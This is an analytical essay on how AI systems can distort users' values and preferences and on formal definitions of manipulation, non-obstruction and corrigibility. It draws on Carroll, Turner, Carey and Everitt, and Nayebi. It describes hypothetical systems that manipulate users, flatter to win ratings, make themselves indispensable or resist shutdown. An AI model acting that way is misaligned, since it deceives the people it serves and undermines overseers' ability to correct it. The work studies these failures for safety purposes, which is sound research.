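The study can't show that Claude's verdicts changed anyone's values. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is manipulative, Claude agrees that he is, and she leaves him. She may have already decided to leave, or a friend may have been about to tell her the same thing. Without a comparison group, the study can't estimate what she would otherwise have thought, so it can't measure Claude's causal influence.

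Sharma and colleagues found no actualized value distortion in this sample, but it may still have occurred, because their method can detect it only if the user recognises the problem and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who has fully adopted Claude's values has no reason to complain, so the most complete distortions are the least likely to be counted. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, they report approval rates for actualized value distortion, which suggests that their classifiers found some there.

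The missing comparison also makes trends harder to interpret. In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose during 2025 and increased sharply around the time Anthropic released new models. The models may have changed how people behaved, and different people may have started using or rating Claude. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

Anthropic could test Claude's effect on users' values directly. When consenting users asked for a moral verdict, Claude could randomly either give one or ask what mattered to them, and researchers could ask both groups about their views a month later. Even this experiment would only compare two ways of responding, so it wouldn't show what users' views would have been without Claude.

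### What the trials leave unmeasured

Opposite changes in individuals can cancel out in an average, as in the example of the partisan column. In the finance studies, 62 per cent of the relevant participants flipped after talking with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, and 35 per cent flipped after reading the cards. Using the chatbot instead of the cards may have made a difference to only 27 people in 100, or to as many as 97 if nobody would have flipped in both cases.

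In health, the cards did better overall, but up to 42 people in 100 could still have strengthened their belief only because they talked with the chatbot. Teng and colleagues put every participant through both conditions, but with different events, so we can't tell from their trial what any one person would have thought of the same event without the chatbot's arguments.

These experiments also can't measure slow change. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months after a study, but not through months of regular use. Suppose each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points. Ten conversations would move someone by 19 points if the effects add up, but only by about 2 if the later conversations just repeat the earlier ones. The follow-up can't distinguish these cases. A longer trial would have to keep the control group away from other chatbots.

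These experiments don't measure how the system affects people who never use it. Some of Claude's users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later regretted sending them. A trial that measured only the sender's beliefs would miss the effect on the recipient. If a chatbot persuaded enough voters to support a policy, the policy would affect everyone, including the control group.

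The trials' main outcomes also don't measure whether people would endorse the change in their views. A 13-point shift counts the same whether the participant learned something true or believed an invented statistic. Asking for approval immediately isn't enough, because users gave Claude more positive ratings than average in conversations where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

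## Which changes of preference count as interference?

A good teacher and a skilled manipulator can change what someone wants by the same amount, so we can't distinguish them by the size of the change. Suppose two apps can each get a woman who never exercises to look forward to three runs a week. One explains what running does for her health and helps her find a route she likes. The other gives her a made-up watch reading indicating that her heart is ageing fast. If her preferences follow the same course in both cases, their distance from any baseline is also the same.

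To treat the two apps differently, a definition needs more information, either about the method or about what she thinks of the change.

### When the reward function can change

The standard model of a system that acts repeatedly is a *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended it to people whose preferences change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* is a tuple

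⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩.

*S* is the set of states of the world and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in, which cover her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ. The rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and how she evaluates it.

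One of their examples is a personal trainer app used by Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. At each step the app either nudges her to work out, which leaves her energized, or does nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the app should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

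The table gives the total reward over five steps, starting with Diana tired.

| Preferences used for scoring | Never nudge | Always nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 50 | −500 |
| Those she has at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Those she ends with | 50 | 500 |

An app leaves her alone if it serves her initial preferences, but nudges her every time if it serves her current or final ones. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

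Each way of scoring also rewards its own kind of influence. Scoring by current preferences rewards the app for making Diana easier to please, provided there is time to benefit. Over two steps, nudging earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving her alone earns 20. Over three steps, nudging earns 100 and leaving her alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, every optimal policy changes her once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't always prevent influence, because some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses users' trust later, so a shorter planning horizon strengthens the incentive to use it.

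Scoring by final preferences rewards the app for making Diana approve of whatever it has done. Even a single nudge then earns 100, because Diana rates it after it has energized her. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers and the model can raise its ratings through flattery or an authoritative tone.

Scoring by initial preferences can hold a person to preferences they no longer have. If Diana had been energized at the start, the app would keep nudging her even if she later tired of it for good reasons. Scoring this way can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences gets him to write poetry and keeps him at it, while he rates every step at −10. The change in his preferences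 is only a side effect, since it doesn't raise the system's score, but he is still miserable.

The total of 300 may not settle Diana's case, even though it counts what she feels at each moment, because it adds tired Diana's ratings to energized Diana's as though both used the same scale. Also, if tired Diana knew how the app used her ratings, she could rate a nudge at −1,000 to stop it, and energized Diana could respond with higher numbers.

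The trainer example, about Diana, and the conspiracy example, about Bob, have the same numbers. Many people would want the app to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the states, actions and rewards can produce both results. Carroll and colleagues accept that one could blame the model for leaving out whatever distinguishes the two cases, but they doubt that designers could get all of that information from people in the form of rewards.

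### No worse than doing nothing

Their own proposal tries to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to *R*_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*. This means that no other passing policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

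If the app nudges Diana *k* times in five steps, tired Diana's total is 50 − 110*k*. A single nudge takes it below 50, so the app does nothing, although energized Diana rates doing nothing at −500. The strength of the objection makes no difference. If tired Diana rated a nudge at 9, one point below being left alone, the app would still do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran object that this criterion would probably often recommend inaction in real situations, and the 2024 paper's examples support them. It recommends doing nothing in the Diana, Bob and Derek examples, and in the clickbait example it recommends ordinary news, which the paper treats as the default.

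Kanwal and Tran's explanation seems wrong. They say that inaction always meets the criterion because it leaves the person's reward function unchanged, but people can change while a system does nothing. Inaction passes the first condition only because it is then compared with itself. The second condition makes the system choose something better than inaction whenever something better passes the first. When nothing better passes, the usual reason is that the reward functions disagree. Θ includes every cognitive state that some policy could produce, so even a version of Bob that only manipulation could create can veto what the system does for him.

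The trainer example probably exaggerates the disagreement, because in it Diana cares only about whether the app nudges her. If tired Diana dislikes each nudge by 20 points but values the fitness it brings at 30, both versions of her prefer the nudges, and the app can act.

The criterion has the opposite fault in the fifth example. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates this situation at −1. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Under the criterion, the system should do this, because each version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Yet anxious Charlie rates his new situation at −5. His anxiety lowers his ratings of both policies equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The criterion ensures that no version of a person will be worse off than under inaction,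 but it doesn't stop a system from turning the person into an unhappier version. An app that got Diana running by making her dread illness could meet the criterion in the same way.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The reward functions show how Diana evaluates the outcome, but the two apps at the start of this section differ in method. In a 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation draw on four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

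Incentives don't distinguish the honest app from the lying one. If both earn money for every run, both have an incentive to change what Diana wants, and so does a human coach who charges by the hour. Intent doesn't distinguish the apps either. According to the survey, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. This excludes an app that sends one cruel message at random while trying things out, but the honest app plans its messages as carefully as the lying one. Intent is also hard to test, because the available definitions refer to the system's model of the world, which is only implicit in a language model.

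Covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her, is a better test. Diana doesn't know that the heart reading is false, so the lying app acts covertly, while the honest app doesn't have to. However, few users know how an app chooses its messages or how its developer trained it, and the survey leaves open which kinds of ignorance count. If these do, the honest app is covert too. Asking users whether they noticed the influence may not help much, since the question can prompt them to say yes.

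Carroll and colleagues also use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A system persuades someone who knows about its influence and agrees to it, and coerces someone who knows but doesn't agree. By this definition, if tired Diana tells the honest app to stop and it keeps sending reminders, it is coercing her. But "coercion" is a strange word for reminders she can swipe away, and they don't leave her with only one acceptable option, which is how the survey describes coercion elsewhere. A persistent app is likely to nag a lot, but nagging seems to fit none of the three categories.

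As for harm, the lying app may leave Diana healthier and happier than she would have been without it. According to the survey, some manipulation may be beneficial, such as forms that make people organ donors unless they opt out. If bypassing someone's reasoning counts as harm in itself, we have to decide whether the app bypassed Diana's reasoning before we can apply the test for harm, so the test can't help us decide that.

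### Wanting to want

None of the four axes covers what Diana thinks about becoming a runner. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin argue that the missing information is people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences over preferences, such as a wish to enjoy running. They object that three methods ignore meta-preferences: rewarding a recommender according to users' original preferences, penalizing departures from what a random feed would produce, and path-specific objectives. Some users like how a recommender has changed their tastes, and Ashton and Franklin think we need meta-preferences to tell those changes from unwelcome ones.

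This gives a reason to treat Diana and Bob differently. When she is tired, Diana may hate nudges and still wish she enjoyed exercise, whereas Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. The dynamic-reward model can't represent such a wish directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a reward function can also evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

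The extension should award points for how long Diana remains a person who likes exercise, because that is what she wished to be. Suppose instead that tired Diana gives 200 points to each change from tired to energized, and the app still serves her initial preferences. Nudging her at all five steps scores 200 − 500 = −300, because she changes only once. Nudging her at the first, third and fifth steps scores 3 × 200 − 3 × 100 + 2 × 10 = 320. The app would do best by letting her get tired again so that it could energize her again.

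A meta-preference can also concern how a preference changes. Both apps give Diana what she wants if she only wants to end up enjoying running, but only the honest app does if she wants to come to enjoy it without anyone lying to her.

Designers have to ask people about this, because behaviour is a poor guide: on the couch, Diana behaves just like someone who is happy there. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues report that the industry has largely abandoned recommenders that use stated preferences, because these predict behaviour less well. Carroll and colleagues suggest in their survey that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. They warn that platforms may have a commercial interest in ignoring the answers, and that respecting some meta-preferences may be wrong,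 since an exercise app shouldn't help someone with an eating disorder to want ever more exercise.

### Would she have resisted?

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is a person's own by how it came about. Roughly, he argued that it is her own if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

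Diana would presumably have resisted if she had seen the app make up the heart reading, so the lying app fails the test. An app that kept her too exhausted or ashamed to think would also fail, even if she didn't resist. The test applies to the desire itself, so it could detect a manipulated desire before Diana has acted on it, which is hard to do under the European rules about distorted decisions.

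It is less clear that the honest app passes the test. Tired Diana dislikes nudges, so she might well resist if she noticed the app's. But the test is better applied to how her desire develops. Diana can object to a reminder at nine o'clock without objecting to coming to like running. If she objects to both, the honest app is interfering with her, however good its advice. Discounting her resistance because tiredness impairs her reflection would give the app an excuse to overrule her every evening.

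To apply the test, someone has to estimate what she would have done with more attention. The trial that labelled a chatbot's manipulative tactics comes close to measuring this for an average user, although such labels can also cause distrust, which could affect the result.

### Accurate beliefs

Kanwal and Tran also speak of meta-preferences, but they mean constraints that limit how a system may change people. They propose five of these themselves, so a constraint can apply to Diana whether or not she shares the preference behind it. Bounded influence is one of the five. Another, *epistemic integrity*, concerns the factual beliefs that her preferences depend on. If err(*b*ₜ) is the error in such a belief at step *t*, a policy is admissible only if

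E[err(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ err(*b*ₜ)

for every such belief. The lying app violates this when it convinces Diana that her heart is ageing fast.

The constraint has the advantage of measuring her beliefs instead of the app's statements. If the app told her only stories about young people who died of heart attacks, she would come to overestimate her own risk even if every story were true, and the constraint would register that.

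As written, though, the constraint is too strict in two ways. First, it applies at every step, so it can forbid an explanation that misleads at first. If the app tells Diana that hard exercise briefly raises the risk of a heart attack, and then that regular exercise lowers the risk overall, her beliefs may get worse before they get better. Second, the formula has no baseline. If a friend tells Diana something false about running, her error rises and the app breaks the constraint unless it corrects the claim, even though the app didn't cause the error. Kanwal and Tran say in words that a system should at least not worsen people's errors, and the formula would express this better if it compared Diana's beliefs with what she would otherwise have believed.

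The constraint covers only factual error, so it misses an app that shames Diana into running or keeps her running with streaks and badges. These methods can work even on someone whose beliefs are all true.

### Approval from a changed person

Kanwal and Tran's *reflective endorsement* constraint could cover those methods, because it asks whether the person approves of what happened. Let τ be the whole course of events and θ_T her preferences at the end. The constraint is

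*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* is her dissatisfaction with τ as judged by θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that designers will tolerate. It is high if she would rather that some readily available alternative had happened.

In the trainer example, energized Diana rates five nudges at 500 and no nudges at −500, so she endorses the nudges. If the app leaves her alone, she stays tired, rates being left alone at 50 and the nudges at −500, and endorses being left alone. Both policies therefore satisfy the constraint. Bob's example has the same numbers, so the policy that turns him into a conspiracy theorist also satisfies it, because he ends up content with the result. The constraint does reject the policy that makes Derek a poet, because he comes to regret the change. It can therefore detect influence that people come to regret, but not influence that changes someone so thoroughly that they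 don't regret it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case of this kind. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and endorses the assistant's influence, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, *inner coherence*, limits conflict between a person's momentary wants and her longer-term goals and values. It may not help Alice either, because the assistant has removed the long-term goal that her wants would have conflicted with.

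A person's later approval of a change in their preferences is evidence that the change was made honestly only if deceived people are less likely to approve. Suppose that 80 per cent of people approve if an app changed their preferences honestly, and 20 per cent approve if it deceived them. One person's approval then multiplies the odds that the app was honest by four. But an app trained to win approval will learn to get it by either method. Once 80 per cent of deceived people also approve, the factor falls to one, and approval is no longer evidence of honesty.

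Approval can still count when the system has shaped the person who gives it. Teachers shape the standards by which their pupils later judge the lessons, and few people think this makes a pupil's gratitude worthless. Approval means more if the system was not rewarded for producing it and the person could still come to disapprove. Someone other than the app's maker could explain to Diana how the app worked and, after she has spent a month without it, ask whether she approves of the change.

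Carroll and colleagues suggest in the 2023 survey that one could also ask people whether they approve of a change both before and after it happens. Alice's assistant would fail the first check, and an honest app would pass both if Diana wanted to enjoy running. But people can't approve in advance of a change they can't yet imagine. This is a minor problem for running but a serious one for education, where pupils often can't judge a subject until they have learned some of it.

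Finally, suppose Diana learns that the heart reading was false and is still glad that she runs. Her approval is well informed and satisfies the reflective-endorsement constraint. The app still interfered by Christman's test, because she would have resisted the lie at the time. The test seems right about the interference, because forgiving the app or deciding that it did her a favour would not change how it got her to run.

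## Can people's ability to get what they choose be protected instead?

Christman's test depends on how a desire came about, which is often hard to find out. Definitions based on preserved ability can be applied without knowing that history, because they protect the range of goals a person could achieve.

Suppose a reader might want to follow football, follow her local election or find a new job. For each goal, the table gives her chance of success over the next month if she had that goal and tried to reach it.

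| Goal | No feed | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow football | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Follow the local election | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Find a new job | 30% | 70% | 35% |

Feed A helps more on average, but it buries news of the election. Alexander Turner, who also helped develop the one-step baseline, calls a system *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal *P* in the set,

*V*_P(on) ≥ *V*_P(off).

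*V*_P(on) is how well she would do at *P* if someone switched the system on and she then acted as she would with that goal. *V*_P(off) is the same without the system. Feed B is non-obstructive for all three goals. Feed A obstructs her even if she only cares about football. The values depend on her real abilities, so a feed that kept the election news in a menu she would never find would still obstruct her.

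Designers have to choose which goals to protect. Every AI system obstructs the goal of never having one switched on, and most people would want a system to obstruct a torturer. Leaving such goals out is a value judgment, but a much easier one than listing the preferences people ought to have.

The inequality resembles Carroll and colleagues' test for an unambiguously desirable policy, which stopped Diana's exercise app from doing anything. But Turner's version lets the person act differently for each goal. If the app has a switch for nudges, tired Diana can turn them off and energized Diana can leave them on. Neither does worse than she would without the app, so the app is non-obstructive.

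Turner treats harmful manipulation as a form of obstruction. Suppose someone asks an assistant which shoes to buy, and she would end up with blue ones whatever she had wanted beforehand. For most of the preferences she could have had, the assistant would have kept her from getting the shoes she wanted.

### Hidden information and replacement systems

Non-obstruction can require a system to withhold information. Suppose a student choosing a course can't yet tell whether she really wants to be an accountant or run her own business. Without help, she would take the same accounting course either way. That course scores 100 for the first goal and 40 for the second. The system knows of another course that scores 99 and 90. If it tells her, she will switch whichever goal is really hers, and her score as a future accountant will fall from 100 to 99. Non-obstruction forbids that fall, so the system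 can't tell her about the other course.

Turner suggested allowing a small loss on each goal. With a margin of 2 per cent, the system may tell the student about the other course. But if that course scored 85 for accountancy, the margin would have to be 15 per cent to allow this. A feed could then make every goal 15 per cent harder to reach without counting as obstructing anyone.

One could instead set the baseline at what the student could achieve without the system but with all its information. She would take the broader course, so the baseline would be 99 and 90. The system's silence would then count as obstruction, because it leaves her with only 40 if she wants to run a business. This works for a single fact about courses. But a system with far more information than she has would count as obstructing her whenever it failed to pass on something useful, and its designers would have to predict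 what she would do with information she has never had.

The off state is also a problem here, as it is for Harms's measure of corrigibility. If a person would reboot a system that failed to start, or launch a similar one, the comparison will show almost no difference between on and off. And if another company is about to release a system that will kill everyone, a system that kills everyone first doesn't count as obstructive. Turner replies that we should use common sense and imagine what people could achieve by their own efforts, without a similar system, over a limited period such as a month. This deals with the problem of replacement systems, but a month is too short to reveal slow harms, such as a person's growing dependence on the system.

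Nobody could compute these values for a real person, because that would require predicting how she would act on each goal in the set, both with the system and without it. Turner accepts this because he offers non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigible systems, not as a training target. He compares it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. This is a fair defense of non-obstruction as a concept, but an auditor would still need something to measure.

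### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines part of the idea. In its causal influence diagram, a system acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system decides whether to comply. The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, or open a new chat window after she has asked it to stop.

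Let *H* = 0 mean that she asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 that the system shuts down, along with any other systems it has created. *U* is her utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If she asked for shutdown, the system would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance*: she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, E[*U*] < E[*U*_{S=0}], meaning that she can expect to do better if the system stops. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
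- *Caution*: E[*U*_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves her no worse off than neutral.

Because the condition uses the intervention do(*H* = 0), it also requires that the chatbot would obey requests she never actually makes. A chatbot that would have defied her fails the condition even if she is happy to keep talking. Similarly, in Pettit's account, Black controls Jones without ever stepping in.

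Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, she asks the system to stop, and it does. The policy is therefore at least as good for her as always shutting down, which the caution condition guarantees is worth at least 0. This is what they mean by avoiding harm. Because the guarantee concerns expected utility, the actual outcome can still be bad for her through bad luck.

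Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable. Without caution, a chatbot could take over a user's bank accounts so thoroughly that shutting it down would leave her 5 units worse off than neutral, while keeping it would leave her only 4 units worse off. A vigilant user would then keep it, and she would be worse off than neutral even though the chatbot would obey her if she told it to shut down.

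For autonomy, they adapt non-obstruction to this setting. The system should leave the person at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if her preferences were different and her requests changed accordingly. Their main theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that doesn't make her less vigilant. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion that corrigibility may be the only way to avoid obstructing people.

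The theorem holds only if the system is certain to follow requests. If it would ignore even one request in a million, one can describe a person for whom that case would be so terrible that she would be better off without the system.

They compare the system with shutting it down after it has already acted, while Turner compares it with never switching it on. The chatbot that controls the user's bank accounts is non-obstructive in their sense, because −4 is better than the −5 she would get by shutting it down. It is obstructive in Turner's sense if she would have had 0 without ever switching it on.

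Carey and Everitt also show why it isn't enough for a system to shut down at the right times. Suppose a user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from a longer chat. A chatbot that leaves her request alone and obeys it gives her ½ on average. Another chatbot manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. She still gets ½, because this chatbot also shuts down exactly when it should, which makes its policy what Carey and Everitt call *shutdown aligned*. But if she cared only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give her −1, and shutting it down would give her 0. The definition detects the manipulation by considering what would happen if she had different preferences, even though the actual user does equally well with either chatbot.

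### Earlier methods that fail

Carey and Everitt test three earlier methods against the definition. *Utility indifference* compensates a system when it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. *Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, is a path-specific objective that ignores the system's effect on the request. Unlike utility indifference, it gives the system a reason to prepare for a request, for example by not creating other systems that would refuse to shut down.

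Both methods fail in an example where the system earns a bonus, unrelated to shutdown, for manipulating its user. The manipulation sometimes stops her from asking for shutdown when she wants it. Neither method counts this effect, which removes the incentive to cause it. Because the system still manipulates her for the bonus under both methods, the influence remains, as it did with the simulated recommender. She ends up with −¼ on average, when shutting the system down would have given her 0.

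The remaining method, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, has a system learn a person's preferences while it tries to satisfy them. In the counterexample, the person wants one of three things, and manipulation distorts what she says she wants. The system manipulates her because it expects to decode the distorted answer and gain a little extra. If it is wrong about how the manipulation distorts her answers, her average payoff is −⅔. A system that did what she asked without manipulating her would have given her ⅔.

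Carey and Everitt propose maximizing the task reward subject to their three conditions. This gives a shutdown-instructable policy whenever one exists, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's utility function. They concede that anyone who had that function could instead build a system to maximize it. They hope designers can approximate the conditions, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person to keep her vigilant.

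They also concede that shutdown instructability doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. A system can still influence her mood, her preferences and her requests about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good that she is right to keep it running. One of their examples is a system that cures cancer and manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A system might even manipulate her into being vigilant.

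*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is also more permissive about influence in favour of shutdown. An earlier version of the problem, by Thornley, required agents not to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. The 2026 paper replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind and, in specified circumstances, forbids agents from trying to prevent them. It drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The remaining rule does not distinguish between encouraging shutdown with an honest warning and doing so with a false alarm.

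*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent whose only goal is to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to correct it. When she tells it to draw cats, it does so because ignoring any of her orders would weaken her ability to correct it. This protects far more of what she asks for than protecting shutdown alone, but a system that had changed what she wanted could still obey all her orders.

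### Nayebi's five objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that Carey and Everitt's framework "assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline". He instead gives a system five objectives in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch available, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task.

The order comes from weights, say 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. A system scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so skipping approval lowers its total by 20 points. Truthfulness also ranges from −1 to 1, impact from −1 to 0 and, in this example, the task from −1 to 1. The system could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on those three, so it waits.

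None of the first four objectives refers to what the person wants, and Nayebi proves that suitable weights make a system corrigible in a single decision. He also proves that a corrigible system can still leave people worse off on average, and that a beneficial system can resist correction.

To prove that his own system benefits people, he assumes vigilance and caution and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. His proposal therefore only half answers his criticism of them. A system can defer to people without knowing their utility function, but the guarantee that they benefit still depends on that function. He also shifts a burden onto the person by assuming that she is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure it.

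The truthfulness objective helps Diana somewhat, but it scores each statement separately, so the exercise app that told her only true stories about heart attacks would get a perfect score. To stay vigilant, she would have to allow for everything the app leaves out.

Nayebi extends his results to many rounds and to objectives that a system has learned imperfectly. The chance of a safety violation stays bounded, but the guarantee of benefit becomes very weak. It holds only if the lowest expected task utility in any safe round is at least the highest utility possible in a round. Read literally, this means every safe round must achieve the maximum utility, and his formula then allows no learning error.

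### Counting the goals a person could reach

One can also protect ability without comparing the system to an off state. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose systems whose objective is to increase people's power, roughly the number of goals each person could reach. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). If *C*(*g*) is the chance that a person would reach goal *g* if she had it, discounted for delay, her power is

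*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²,

where the sum covers every goal in the set. The exponent could be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The measure is counterfactual because it includes goals that the person doesn't have. But it only ranks situations, so it isn't enough to determine whether anyone has interfered with her. To calculate it, the system needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their mistakes and social norms, but it doesn't have to learn what anyone actually wants.

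If we ignore delay, the reader at the start of this section has 0.12 bits of power without a feed, 0.63 with feed A and 0.27 with feed B. Feed A gives her the most power even though it buries the election. Because of the exponent, this kind of trade can increase power even when the gains and losses are equal. For example, a feed that cut her chance of following the election from 60 to 50 per cent and raised her chance of following football from 80 to 90 per cent would increase her power from 0.12 to 0.20 bits.

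Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they think reliable options should count for more than uncertain ones. Between people, their objective instead favours moving power to whoever has less. A city could reasonably want both properties in a system that runs its buses. But as a definition of interference, the measure would let a feed make up for hiding election news by covering more football.

### When the goals themselves change

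Each of these definitions requires us to imagine a person with different goals. A system can also change her actual goals, and the result then depends on what we assume she does next.

Suppose the reader wants to follow the election and would succeed 60 per cent of the time without a feed. A new feed doesn't make the news harder to find, but half the time it makes her lose interest and stop trying. If we calculate *V*_P(on) as though she keeps trying, it is 60 per cent and the feed is non-obstructive. If we let her lose interest but still score the result by her original goal, *V*_P(on) is 30 per cent and the feed is obstructive.

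Turner's shoe example fits the second reading, because it judges the purchase by what the buyer wanted beforehand. But an honest article that convinced half of such readers that the election didn't matter would also reduce the figure to 30 per cent. The second reading therefore protects people's original goals from good arguments as well as manipulation. To allow the article and forbid the feed, we would again have to say which changes in preference are legitimate.

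Heitzig and Potham use the first reading, since *C*(*g*) assumes that she acts on goal *g* at every later step. Their measure counts every goal in the set, regardless of which one she has, so it gives a system no motive for the brainwashing that worried Harms. For the same reason, it does not fall if a system changes her goals as a side effect. The 2025 version can also give a system a reason to change how she thinks, since people who choose their actions more rationally can reach more goals. A system might do this by teaching her or by means she would welcome less.

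Carey and Everitt's theorem covers changes in preferences but treats them as imposed from outside the model. Carey and Everitt take the person's utility function *U* as given, so they don't say whether it should follow her old preferences or her new ones after the system has changed them.

Definitions based on ability therefore mostly assume that the problem of preference change has been solved. They are still useful for cases such as the buried election, but they need another definition to cover changes in what a person wants. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health, could still ask it how to eat well and might get excellent advice. None of her possible goals has become harder to reach, but she no longer wants to eat well.

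## Which definitions hold against a far more capable optimizer?

In most of the examples so far, the system had few options and its designers could see what each one did. A recommender chose between a football report and a partisan column, and a game chose between two opponents. A definition that gives the right answer in such cases can still fail against a better *optimizer*, meaning a system that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective.

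A definition holds against a far more capable optimizer if it still separates interference from acceptable influence when the system has these abilities:

1. *Foresight*: it can predict how each available action would change a particular person.
2. *Missing routes*: it can affect her by routes that the designers left out of their causal graph.
3. *Shaped baselines*: it can change the course of events with which the designers compare its behaviour.
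4. *Model errors*: it can find the rare actions on which a learned model of her preferences is badly wrong.

A single one of these abilities can be enough to defeat a definition.

### When the system can foresee every answer

Foresight causes trouble even if the system never lies. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a hypothetical valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time for every album, so the valet could skew the will by putting flattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose photos relevant to that.

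This works only if the billionaire knows what he wants to base the decision on. Suppose he wants to give the money to a good charity instead, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could start with how much good each dollar does, with administrative costs, or with moving stories about the people helped. Each starting point is reasonable and fits something the billionaire already half believes. But if the valet can foresee that each leads to a different charity, he chooses the charity by choosing where to start. Saying nothing doesn't avoid this, because he can foresee where that leads too.

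The number of answers offered can greatly affect the results of even a short survey. The website Clearer Thinking asked a group of mostly conservative Americans whether their country spends too much or too little on defence. Half chose from two answers and half from three. In the first group 61 per cent chose "too little", compared with 30 per cent in the second. The extra option may simply have suited undecided people, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But when the answer determines something, such as a budget or a bequest, whoever sets the number of options has a lot of influence over the result.

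The argument is weaker for people whose minds are made up, because the valet has power only over people whose answers depend on the wording. If the billionaire would pick the same charity after any honest introduction, the valet can foresee the choice without making it for him, just as a friend can know what he will order without choosing his dinner.

However, a system that can consider more honest wordings can find one that changes the answer for more people. Suppose each honest wording independently has a 5 per cent chance of changing a particular person's answer. A system that can consider ten wordings has a 40 per cent chance of finding one that changes it, and a system that can consider a hundred has a 99 per cent chance. Real wordings resemble each other, so the actual chance would rise more slowly, and some people would give the same answer to all of them.

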